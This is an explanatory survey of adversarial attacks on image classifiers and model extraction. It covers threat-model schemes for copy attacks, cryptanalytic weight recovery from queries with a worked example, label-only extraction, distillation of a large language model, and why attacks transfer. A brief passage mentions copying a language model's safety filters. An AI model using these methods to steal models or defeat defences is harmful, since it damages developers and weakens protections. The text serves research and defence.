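Fenaux and Kerschbaum use these oracles in a game modelled on those that cryptographers use to define security. The defender has a training function, a classification function and a detector that tries to flag adversarial images. The attacker has a set of oracles and a method for generating altered images. One round goes like this:

1. The defender trains the target.
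2. The attacker asks an oracle for the detector, and may get only an approximation of it.
3. The attacker generates an altered image and checks it against their version of the detector. They keep generating until an image passes or the method repeats itself.
4. If the last image still fails the check, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the defender runs the real detector on it. If the detector flags the image, the attacker loses.
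6. The target classifies the image. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the particular wrong label they wanted.

A perturbation budget is the special case in which the detector flags any image further than $\epsilon$ from the original and the attacker knows this rule exactly. More generally, the detector could stand for a person who looks at the image, or for a requirement that a malicious file still run.

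The average result over many rounds of the game is the expected success rate of one generating method. For an untargeted attack with an ordinary budget, copy risk is the highest expected success rate that any generating method can reach with the given oracles and resources.

### The five attackers of Mądry and colleagues

As an example, Fenaux and Kerschbaum fill in the four categories for the attackers that Mądry and colleagues tested:

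| Attacker | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. PGD on the target | Weights | None | Loss function | Full awareness |
| 2. PGD on the target with a different loss | Weights | None | None | Full awareness |
| 3. PGD on a retrained copy | Scores and architecture | Training data | Original function | Full awareness |
| 4. PGD on an undefended copy | Scores and architecture | Training data | Original function | None |
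| 5. PGD on a copy with another architecture | Possible architectures | Training data | Original function | Full awareness |

Attacker 1 needs to know the training loss because PGD climbs it. Attacker 2 brings a loss of their own, which compares the score of the correct class directly with the scores of the others. (The defence entry for attacker 1 follows the worked example in the paper's text. It makes no practical difference, because adversarial training adds no separate part to the network and its whole effect is in the weights.)

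Attackers 3 and 4 are indistinguishable in the scheme of Suya and colleagues but differ in the last column here, so giving the defence its own column is an improvement.

Two of the entries are doubtful, though. The table gives attackers 3 and 4 access to the target's scores, but neither attack queries the target. And attacker 4 can't really have the original training function. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe that function as including adversarial training, so anyone who had it would know the defence. It would be more accurate to give attacker 4 some facts about training (the optimiser, the number of steps) and leave out the adversarial part. When the defence is a way of training, the training and defence columns overlap, and a careless entry can hide the difference between these two attackers.

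The four columns only partly order the attackers. Attacker 3 knows at least as much as attacker 5 in every column, so attacker 3's copy risk is at least as high. Attackers 4 and 5 aren't comparable, because attacker 4 has the exact architecture and attacker 5 knows the defence. Attackers 1 and 3 aren't comparable either, since nobody can compute the training data from the weights. But more knowledge can't raise attacker 1's copy risk, because with the weights and enough computing time it already equals the worst-case risk.

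### Scoring an attack

A raw success rate flatters attacks on bad classifiers, because it includes images that the target would have got wrong anyway. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest a relative score, which is the square of the success rate minus the square of the error rate on unaltered images. Their survey includes a copy attack called BIA (for "Beyond ImageNet Attack"). In one version, the attacker knows the training data, the training function and a list of possible architectures. It succeeded 93.48% of the time on average against five undefended ImageNet networks, which got 25.14% of unaltered images wrong. The score is

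$$0.9348^2 - 0.2514^2 = 0.8739 - 0.0632 = 0.811$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the attack lowers the error rate. Because a difference of squares equals the plain difference multiplied by the sum, the same increase in error scores higher on a worse model. An attack that raises the error rate from 10% to 30% scores 0.08, while one that raises it from 60% to 80% scores 0.28. This works against the purpose of the score and makes attacks on robust models look negligible. A paper should report the error rates with and without the attack, so that readers can calculate any score they like.

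The survey also shows that a single attack's success rate is a poor measure of how much the attacker's knowledge helps. Two attacks with access to the weights of the same defended CIFAR-10 network succeeded 21.32% and 46.99% of the time. The stronger one also used the training loss, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap and think the weaker attack made poor use of the information it had.

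They conclude that copy attacks may be less difficult than researchers thought. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the best copy attack came within 7.3 percentage points of the best attack that used the weights. They report similar strength against defended networks, with an average success rate of 47.52%. But their five results average 42.52%, and most of the attacks they use for comparison, which had the weights, were run on other networks. Against the network defended by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the copy attack succeeded only 21.6% of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate of 12.9%.

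In a review of 83 papers, almost all from 2022 or later, none of the attacks used any information about a defence. Most of the copy attacks that the review studied in detail used the target's training function to build the copy, but the papers didn't list this as an assumption.

### Other ways to record what the attacker knows

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues listed what an attacker may know: all or part of the training set, how the system turns a file into features, the type of classifier, the trained model itself, or the classifier's answers to inputs the attacker chooses. *Wild Patterns* turns this list into a tuple $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ of training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters, and puts a hat on anything the attacker has to estimate. The tuple for an attacker with perfect knowledge has no hats. If the attacker knows the features and the algorithm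 but has to collect their own data, the tuple is $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat w)$. In the "zero-knowledge" case everything has a hat, but Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something. For example, if a network classifies pictures of animals, the attacker knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its input features are the pixels.

Suciu and colleagues describe the attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: the features the attacker can read, the learning algorithm they use, the training instances they have, and their leverage, which is the set of features they can change. In the terms used above, leverage belongs with the perturbation budget. For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues ask whether a paper states a limit on the attacker and whether it tests that limit, which is a quick way to find hidden assumptions.

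They also distinguish the success an attacker sees on the copy from the success the attack would have on the target. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker's copy received images with a three-pixel frame cropped off. The attack fooled the copy 67% of the time and the target 3% of the time. Hidden features can therefore protect a system well against this kind of attack, which helps explain why malware detectors often use undisclosed ones. Designers of image classifiers can usually hide much less.

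In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) replace the list of known facts with a set of models. Their attacker knows a class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the target, has data similar to the training data, can train a representative classifier from $\mathcal{F}$, and makes no queries. The class can be as narrow as the target alone or as broad as every network of a certain family. The attacker looks for a generator $g$ of altered images that solves

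$$\max_{g} \; \min_{f_c \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_c(g(x, y, z)), y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $z$ is a random input that lets $g$ vary its output. The inner minimum picks the classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ that is hardest to fool, so the solution guarantees a certain loss on every possible target. Copy risk instead averages over the targets that the attacker might face. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains even one very robust classifier, the guarantee will be weak, even though the attacker may do well against nearly all the others.

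Bose and colleagues prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped if the loss and the distance are convex, the generator can be any function that respects the budget, and $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its classifiers. The game then has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. At the equilibrium, a generator made knowing only $\mathcal{F}$ does as much damage to the most robust classifier as the best direct attack would, so keeping the weights secret gives that classifier no protection.

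Linear classifiers meet the conditions. For them, the best generator moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in a fixed direction for each class, which brings the two class averages closer together. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks with a fixed architecture don't meet the conditions, so for those networks the result is suggestive at most.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), and counts knowledge of any defences as part of white-box knowledge. It refers readers to Suciu and colleagues for details of the grey-box range. It separately lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, limits on control over labels, and query access.

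These labels work as shorthand, but they don't indicate how dangerous an attacker is. One of NIST's examples of a grey-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. That knowledge is enough to run PGD on the target. The attacker with an undefended copy, who had little success against the target of Mądry and colleagues, is also grey-box.

| Scheme | How it records knowledge | Place for the defence | Place for resources |
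|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | List of five items | None | Number of samples for the copy |
| *Wild Patterns* | Tuple of four parts, with hats for estimates | Inside the learning algorithm | None |
| Suciu and colleagues | Four dimensions | Under the dimension it hides or hardens | Separate budget constraints |
| Bose and colleagues | Class of possible targets | A narrower class | None |
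| Fenaux and Kerschbaum | Oracles in four categories | Its own category | Query count |
| NIST | Three labels | Inside the white-box label | Query access, as a capability |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's four categories, with an added line for resources, are probably the best choice for a copy attack on an image classifier. The FAIL dimensions suit malware better because a malware attacker may not know the features and often can't change all of them.

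### Which secrets a developer may keep

Every threat model short of a full direct attack leaves something out of $K$, and the developer has to justify each omission. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret. It must be easy to replace, meaning that there is an efficient way to generate a new one if it leaks. It must also be impossible to extract, meaning that an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about it.

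Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the developer adds to the network's output. Suppose the attacker expects the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for some image and observes (0.9, −0.1, 0.3). Subtracting the expected output from the observed one gives the secret, (0.2, −0.3, 0.2), which is the same for every image. The developer can easily replace the vector, but the attacker can extract the new one with a single query. The imagined target with the brightened and darkened pixels fails similarly, although the attacker needs one query per image.

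Random numbers that the system draws anew for each input are a better secret, because what the attacker learns about them from one answer doesn't apply to the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore give their white-box attacker the distribution of the random numbers but not the numbers themselves. Key-based defences try to meet the two conditions in other ways.

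The trained weights meet neither condition very well, because replacing them means training the network again and an attacker can learn something about them from the target's answers. A developer can still leave the weights out of $K$, but should then state how many queries the attacker gets and test the defence using copies of the model built with those queries.

### A threat-model statement

The statement below uses illustrative numbers for an imaginary defence on CIFAR-10. It fixes everything in the formula for copy risk: the target, the budget $\epsilon$, the knowledge $K$ and the resources $B$. It also gives a figure that would refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the stated threat model. Someone who fools this target by changing pixels by 12/255, which exceeds the budget, has learned something useful about it but hasn't broken the defence.

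> The target is a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with PGD. The attacker wants it to mislabel test images and doesn't mind which wrong label it gives. They may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and they submit one altered version of each image. They know the architecture, the full training set and the training code, including all the adversarial training settings, but not the trained weights or the random seed. The developer can replace both by retraining the network, which takes 30 GPU-hours. Before the attack, the attacker may send the target any 10,000 images except altered versions of the test images, and see the predicted labels. They have 500 GPU-hours, enough to train about 15 copies and attack them by any method. The developer claims that no such attacker can reduce accuracy on the 10,000 test images below 60%, but doesn't claim this for an attacker who has the weights.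 The developer reports ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a direct attack as separate figures.

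## How close a copy can an attacker obtain?

The attacker in that statement has the training recipe and a limited number of queries. Other attackers have no recipe but many more queries, or are attacking a chatbot that returns only text. How close their copies come depends partly on how "close" is defined, because a copy can perform the target's task equally well and still make quite different mistakes.

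An attacker may not need a close copy. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed that evading a classifier can be easier than reconstructing it. A spammer needs only one wording that gets past the filter and still sells the product, and doesn't need to know how the filter treats other emails. Reconstruction was also feasible for simple classifiers. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) reports that Lowd and Meek extracted linear classifiers using only the predicted labels. One way to do this is to find an email on the boundary between spam and non-spam, change one feature, and see how much another has to change to bring the email back to the boundary. If removing two capitalised words offsets adding one exclamation mark, an exclamation mark has twice the weight of a capitalised word.

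Neural networks have no such simple boundary. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and others trained a substitute network to imitate the target. In outline, their attacker does this:

1. Collect a small set of images similar to the target's training data.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the copy on the labelled images.
4. Use the copy's gradients to shift each image in the direction that changes the copy's answer fastest, which gives new images nearer to the boundaries between classes.
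5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.

If the attacker generates one new image from each existing image, the set doubles every round, so they only have to find 100 images to have 6,400 after six rounds.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals for an attacker copying a model. Task accuracy means the copy gives the right answers. Fidelity means it gives the target's answers, including the wrong ones. Functional equivalence is the extreme case, where the copy agrees with the target on every possible input, even pure noise.

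Suppose a target labels ten test images and gets images 9 and 10 wrong. Two copies are just as accurate:

| Model | Images it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 and 10 | 80% | – |
| Copy A | 9 and 10, with the target's wrong labels | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |

Copy B disagrees with the target on four images, the two that the copy gets wrong and the two that the target gets wrong. These two copies are the extremes of fidelity. If the target's accuracy is $a$ and the copy's is $b$, fidelity can range from $a + b - 1$ to $1 - |a - b|$.

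Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. In most of the networks described here, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU). Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's behaviour, so no number of queries can reveal which version the developer has.

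### Copies made by training

An attacker usually builds a copy by training a model on the target's answers. Developers do the same with their own models, often to get a smaller one, and call this distillation.

Copying a model's ordinary accuracy can take very few queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and a target with 95.75% accuracy. The attacker queried the target on only 250 of the images and trained the copy with MixMatch, a method that also trains on unlabelled images, using estimated labels. The copy had 88.0% accuracy and 88.8% fidelity. With 4,000 queries, these rose to 93.3% and 94.0%.

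The 94.0% agreement is weaker evidence of close copying than it appears, because two classifiers this accurate must agree on at least 89% of the images. Most of what the copy learned from the target was probably the correct labels.

A much bigger target was harder to match. It had 193 million parameters, its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram images, and it classified 84.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The attacker had it label about 130,000 images and trained a copy that reached 64.5%. The same network trained on the data set's own labels reached 62.5%, so access to the target added two percentage points.

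Jagielski and colleagues also tested how high a copy's fidelity can be when the attacker knows everything about the training except its randomness. They repeatedly trained copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and varied two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the training images. They made the altered images by running FGSM on the target with a budget of 25/255.

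| Test inputs | Fidelity, different randomness | Fidelity, same randomness as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even with the same starting weights and the same image order, the copies didn't match the target, because graphics processors don't always carry out a calculation in exactly the same way and training amplifies the tiny differences. More queries can't remove this kind of disagreement. An attacker who measured fidelity only on ordinary images would also greatly overestimate how closely the copy matches the target on the images that matter for the attack.

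### Recovering the weights from queries

An attacker can also calculate the weights instead of learning them. This works for ReLU networks because each neuron is either on or off, and the output is a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches. When a neuron does switch, the slope of the output changes, and the attacker can work out that neuron's weights from the change.

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

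$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\max(0,\; 3x_1 - 6x_2 + 3)$$

The attacker can see the output but not the numbers 2, 3, −6 and 3. They proceed as follows:

1. Move along a line through the input space until the slope of the output changes. Suppose this happens at (1, 1), which is on the crease because $3 - 6 + 3 = 0$.
2. Measure how much the slope changes there along each input. It changes by 6 along $x_1$ and by 12 along $x_2$, so the second weight is twice as large as the first.
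3. Move both inputs together. The slope changes by 6, which is 12 minus 6 and not 12 plus 6, so the weights have opposite signs.
4. Set the first weight to 1, which makes the second −2. The sum must be zero at (1, 1), so the constant is 1.
5. Check which side of the crease is flat. The neuron is off there, and this settles the overall sign.
6. Query (2, 1), where the output is 6 and the recovered sum is $2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. The outgoing weight is therefore 6.

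The copy is $6\max(0, x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)$. None of its weights match the target's, but the two functions are identical.

Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer. For networks of up to 50,000 parameters, their copies agreed with the target on every test image. At 100,000 parameters, the copy agreed on 99.98% of test images and took about 1.2 million queries to make. They then used some training to correct errors in the recovered weights, and every adversarial example made on the resulting copies fooled the target.

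Deeper networks are harder to copy because the attacker can't tell at first which layer a crease belongs to and can only control the inputs of later neurons indirectly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated copying a network as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. They recovered the first layer, used it to work out what the second layer receives, and repeated this for each later layer. For a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000003. Their deepest network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

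The attack assumes unusually broad access to the target. The attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output calculated with 64-bit precision. The attack also assumes that the network is made of linear pieces. Carlini and colleagues think that most of these assumptions could be relaxed, but not the last one.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the running time of extraction, which had grown exponentially with the number of neurons. It applied its techniques to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) credit a 2026 paper with first showing that end-to-end extraction was feasible on trained networks, so the 2023 attack was not yet a complete extraction.

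### When the target returns only labels

Most services don't show their raw outputs, and many return only a label. An attacker can still use labels to find where the target's answer changes from one class to another. In a ReLU network, this border is made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it crosses a neuron's crease. The attacker collects many of these bends, groups those that belong to the same neuron, and calculates that neuron's weights from the group. They then have to find out on which side of the crease the neuron is active.

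*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to achieve functional equivalence this way, on networks of up to 100,000 parameters, but finding the signs took exponential time. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini and others published a polynomial-time method. However, their tests on trained networks relied on access to the target's internals for some steps, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found a gap in the theory. Even one neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, because it rarely produces a bend, and finding an input where it switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

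Ito and colleagues say they were the first to complete the whole attack on trained deep networks using only labels. They worked out the signs from the bends they had already collected, without further queries. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies gave the same label as the targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Random inputs are a demanding test, even though they look nothing like the digits and clothes the networks had learned to recognise. The copies that Jagielski and colleagues made by training agreed with their target on only about 60% of random noise.

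Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that applies the same few filters all over the image. They recovered both of its convolutional layers, which have roughly 2,600 parameters, from labels alone in 12.65 hours, using about 2 billion queries. The result doesn't cover the fully connected layers that follow. They also grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2025 method.

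These networks are tiny by current standards, and progress on size has been slow. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out query-based recovery for the larger convolutional networks it studies, partly because those networks calculate with 16-bit numbers. The attacker has to measure small differences between nearly equal outputs, and a 16-bit number has only about three significant digits. Inside access doesn't guarantee a good copy either. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) let their attacker see gradients, hidden activations and some of the target's parameters, then finished the copy using labels. The copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with their targets 56.4% and 58.3% of the time.

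Jagielski and colleagues also prove a theoretical limit on copying. Some small networks take an enormous number of queries to recover because they respond only to a tiny fraction of possible inputs, which the attacker has to find by luck. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such networks, but a neuron that almost never switches poses a mild version of the same problem.

For a realistic image classifier, then, an attacker without the weights has to train a copy.

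### Copying an adversarially trained target

Two papers appear to disagree about whether a copy of a robust target inherits its robustness as well as its accuracy.

Khaled and colleagues copied networks that read house numbers from street photographs. Their attacker sent unrelated ImageNet pictures to the target and trained a copy with a different architecture on the target's scores for them. Adversarially trained targets were easier to copy. With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary target agreed with it 57.5% of the time, while the best copy of an adversarially trained target reached 65.8%. With 50,000 queries, the two rates were closer, at 84.8% and 87.4%. Copies of robust targets were about as robust as the targets.

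Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, found almost the opposite. Their target was a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained with PGD and returned only labels. The attacker had 5,000 images and started from a public network trained on other images. A copy trained on the target's labels for ordinary images acquired the target's accuracy but almost none of its robustness.

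Li and colleagues then designed a better kind of query, the uncertain example, for which the copy gives every class nearly the same score (about 0.1 each with ten classes). The attacker starts with an ordinary image and runs PGD on the copy to make the scores more equal. The attacker then asks the target for a label, trains the copy on it, and repeats the process with the updated copy. These images are close to where several classes meet, so each label helps locate the target's boundaries. The method is called Boundary Entropy Searching Thief (BEST).

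| Images sent to the target | Accuracy of copy | Fidelity | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 74.1% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Papernot's shifted images | 64.0% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| Uncertain examples | 71.5% | 82.3% | 29.1% |

The copies built from ordinary images and from uncertain examples agree with the target almost equally often on test images, but only the copy built from uncertain examples reproduces a good part of the defence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even this copy, made by BEST, is less robust than its target.

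The conflict with Khaled and colleagues probably comes from how they measured robustness. They explain in their discussion that they crafted the adversarial examples to fool the target, so the copies faced only a transfer attack, while Li and colleagues attacked the copies directly. A copy with a different architecture, trained on different pictures, would look fairly robust under a transfer attack even if it weren't. The targets used by Khaled and colleagues may not have been very robust either. Adversarial training raised their accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to about 96.4%, whereas it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 8 points. The results of Li and colleagues are the better guide to how robust a copy is.

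An attacker who suspects adversarial training could also collect labels from the target and then train the copy adversarially. Li and colleagues tried this with their 5,000 images. The copies lost accuracy and overfitted, becoming robust on the training images but less so on new ones. An attacker with the full training set and the recipe can avoid this problem by retraining the target's network as Mądry and colleagues did, without querying the target. For a robust image classifier, the data may be more useful to the attacker than access to the target.

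### Copying a language model

Nobody can currently recover all the weights of a large language model by querying it. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 700,000 times the size of the network whose weights took 3 million queries to recover in 2020. The search for creases also requires moving the input along a line in tiny steps, which an attacker can't do when the model accepts only text.

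Distillation still works, since the attacker can collect the model's responses and train a smaller model on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, 2026) compared six ways of doing this under the same conditions. The target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the copy started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the attacker could send 1,000 queries. They measured capability by average accuracy on six standard tests, and fidelity by a score that compares the copy's answers to open-ended questions with the target's (about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones).

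| Method | How it trains the copy | Capability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the target's full responses | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | On answers picked out of the responses | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | On full responses, including those to follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |

The copies made by SeqKD and Model Leeching solve the same share of the problems, but they differ in fidelity, because the one trained only on extracted answers doesn't write like the target. Two of the other methods, which use more elaborate training objectives, produced less capable copies than simply imitating the responses did. The model used for the copy was already capable before the attack, so extraction doesn't account for all of the 61%.

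More queries didn't reliably produce better copies. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's copies stayed about as capable, while those made with Model Leeching and QEDKS became less capable. The fidelity of SeqKD's copies also dropped sharply at 10,000 queries. Limiting each user to a few thousand queries may therefore inconvenience users and add little protection, at least against these methods.

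Researchers have also studied how well an attacker could copy the safety filters around a language model, which are often much smaller models than the one they protect.

### What each kind of access buys

The figures below come from different networks and data sets, so they show roughly how close a copy an attacker can obtain but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Attacker's access | Target | Cost | Fidelity of the copy |
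|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Any network | A download | 100% |
| Training data, recipe and the target's labels (Jagielski and colleagues) | Fashion-MNIST network | One training run | 93% on test images, 67% on adversarial examples |
| Unlabelled training images and the target's scores (Jagielski and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 network | 250 to 4,000 queries | 89–94% on test images |
| Unrelated images and the target's scores (Khaled and colleagues) | Adversarially trained house-number network | 50,000 queries | Up to 87% on test images |
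| Similar images and the target's labels (Li and colleagues) | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | 5,000 starting images | 82% on test images, with part of the robustness |
| Raw outputs at 64-bit precision (Carlini and colleagues, 2020) | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 3 million queries, under an hour | Practically identical on all inputs |
| Labels at high precision (Ito and colleagues) | Four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Queries chosen to find bends in the class borders | Over 98% on random inputs |
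| Text responses (Liu and colleagues) | Language model with 70 billion parameters | 1,000 queries and fine-tuning a smaller model | Similar answers (score up to 0.35), no recovery of weights |

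## What makes an attack on a copy work on the real model?

A copy that agrees with the target on 94% of test images may still be nearly useless to an attacker. PGD follows the copy's gradient to find a change to the image that raises the copy's loss, and the altered image fools the target only if that change also raises the target's loss. This depends largely on whether the two models' gradients point in similar directions, which fidelity (how often the models agree) doesn't measure.

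### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much an attacker loses by using a copy. Write $\ell$ for the target's loss and $\hat\ell$ for the copy's. If the budget is small enough for the target's loss to be roughly linear within it, then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell$$

The attacker can't see $\nabla_x \ell$ and has to use the copy's gradient. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the change that raises the copy's loss most points along that gradient and uses the whole budget:

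$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat\ell\|_2}$$

Putting this change into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell^\top \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat\ell\|_2} = \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In a direct attack the angle is zero and the loss rises by $\epsilon \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$. A copy attack raises the loss by $\cos\theta$ times that amount, regardless of the length of the copy's gradient. If the cosine is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

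For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how far an attacker must move an input to reach the target's boundary. Suppose the input lies 0.5 from that boundary, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the copy's attack direction and the shortest path to the boundary. Moving the input a distance $d$ in the copy's direction brings it $d\cos\theta$ closer, so the attacker needs $d = 0.5/\cos\theta$.

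| Attack | Cosine | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy at 60 degrees | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Copy at about 84 degrees | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Copy at 90 degrees | 0 | No distance is enough |

A tester with a budget of 0.8 and the copy at 60 degrees would wrongly conclude that the target is safe at this input.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the copy's gradient, and each pixel's effect is proportional to the size of the target's gradient at that pixel. If the two gradients have the same sign on pixels that make up 75% of the target's total gradient size, summed over pixels, those pixels add 75% of the gain from a direct attack and the others subtract 25%, so the attack achieves half the direct attack's gain.

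The angles between real networks' gradients are wide. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, ResNet18 as the copy and VGG16 as the target. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the gradients are clearly related. But the formula implies that the copy attack still needs about seven times the direct attack's budget.

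PGD on this kind of copy nevertheless fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time at 8/255. (This is an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the cosine is only a rough guide.) This is probably because an ordinary network's loss is so steep that a direct attack needs only a small part of the budget, so an attack made on a copy can waste the rest and still succeed. Adversarial training removes most of this spare budget. If a direct attack on a defended target already needs most of the budget, an attack made on a copy with a cosine of 0.141 is unlikely to work. This would explain why attacks made on the undefended copy had so little effect on the target of Mądry and colleagues.

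### Agreement without alignment

Suppose two features of the data always have equal values, so that every ordinary input has the form $(t, t)$. The target outputs "yes" when the first feature is positive, and the copy outputs "yes" when the second is. They give the same output on every ordinary input, so the copy's fidelity is 100%. But the target's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the copy's is $(0, 1)$, so the cosine between them is zero. An attacker who follows the copy's gradient will change only the second feature, which has no effect on the target.

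Two models can also have identical gradients and still disagree. For example, if the target answers "yes" when the first feature is above 0 and the copy answers "yes" when that feature is above 1, they disagree on every input where the feature is between 0 and 1.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Training determines a network's answers on images like those in the training data, but the gradient also includes directions in which the data never vary. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that where training data are sparse, the random starting weights largely determine the decision boundary. This fits the finding of Jagielski and colleagues that retrained copies agree with their target much less often on adversarial examples than on test images.

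### Why simple copies can be better

Demontis and colleagues tested their theory on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained targets on 5,900 images and copies on 5,900 others, without querying the target. They used six kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks and random forests, each in a simple and a complex version. (A simple version is one that the training keeps smooth, for example by penalising large weights.)

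The cosine between the copy's and the target's gradients on unaltered images predicted fairly well how close an attack made on the copy came to matching a direct attack on the target. An attacker who lacks the target's gradient can't calculate this cosine, but a developer can, and doesn't need to run an attack to do so.

Attacks made on simple copies also transferred better on average than attacks made on complex copies of the same kind, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the copy's training data. Demontis and colleagues say this is because a simple copy's loss changes less when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample from the same source. If the loss at a given altered image varies a lot between samples, the high-loss points that the attack finds are probably specific to one sample, and the target won't have them.

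A similar experiment on Android malware, with up to 30 added features per file, broadly confirmed these results. The models were small by the standards of image recognition. The comparison also works only within one kind of classifier, because simplicity means something different for a linear model than for a neural network.

Some targets can be fooled using almost any copy. Random forests have no gradient, yet examples made on most of the other models fooled them with small changes. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool in the malware experiment, where the attacker could change only a few features and so rarely affected all the trees.

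### Smoothness against similarity

The cosine compares the gradients only at the original image. If the loss is strongly curved, the gradient's direction changes after a small change to the image. Zhang and colleagues measure this curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This eigenvalue gives the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves, and they call a model smooth if it is small. For example, if the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 4, moving the image by 0.25 can change the gradient by as much as its own length, and the attacker would then learn little from its initial direction.

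Zhang and colleagues used this to explain a pattern that others had noticed. Copies adversarially trained with a small budget produce better attacks on ordinary targets than undefended copies do, but the advantage shrinks and then reverses as the training budget grows. In their measurements, a small budget makes the copy much smoother and reduces alignment only slightly. Raising the budget further hardly makes the copy any smoother, while its gradients keep moving away from those of ordinary networks. They suspect that training on altered images causes this drift, because the copy then learns from different data than the target did.

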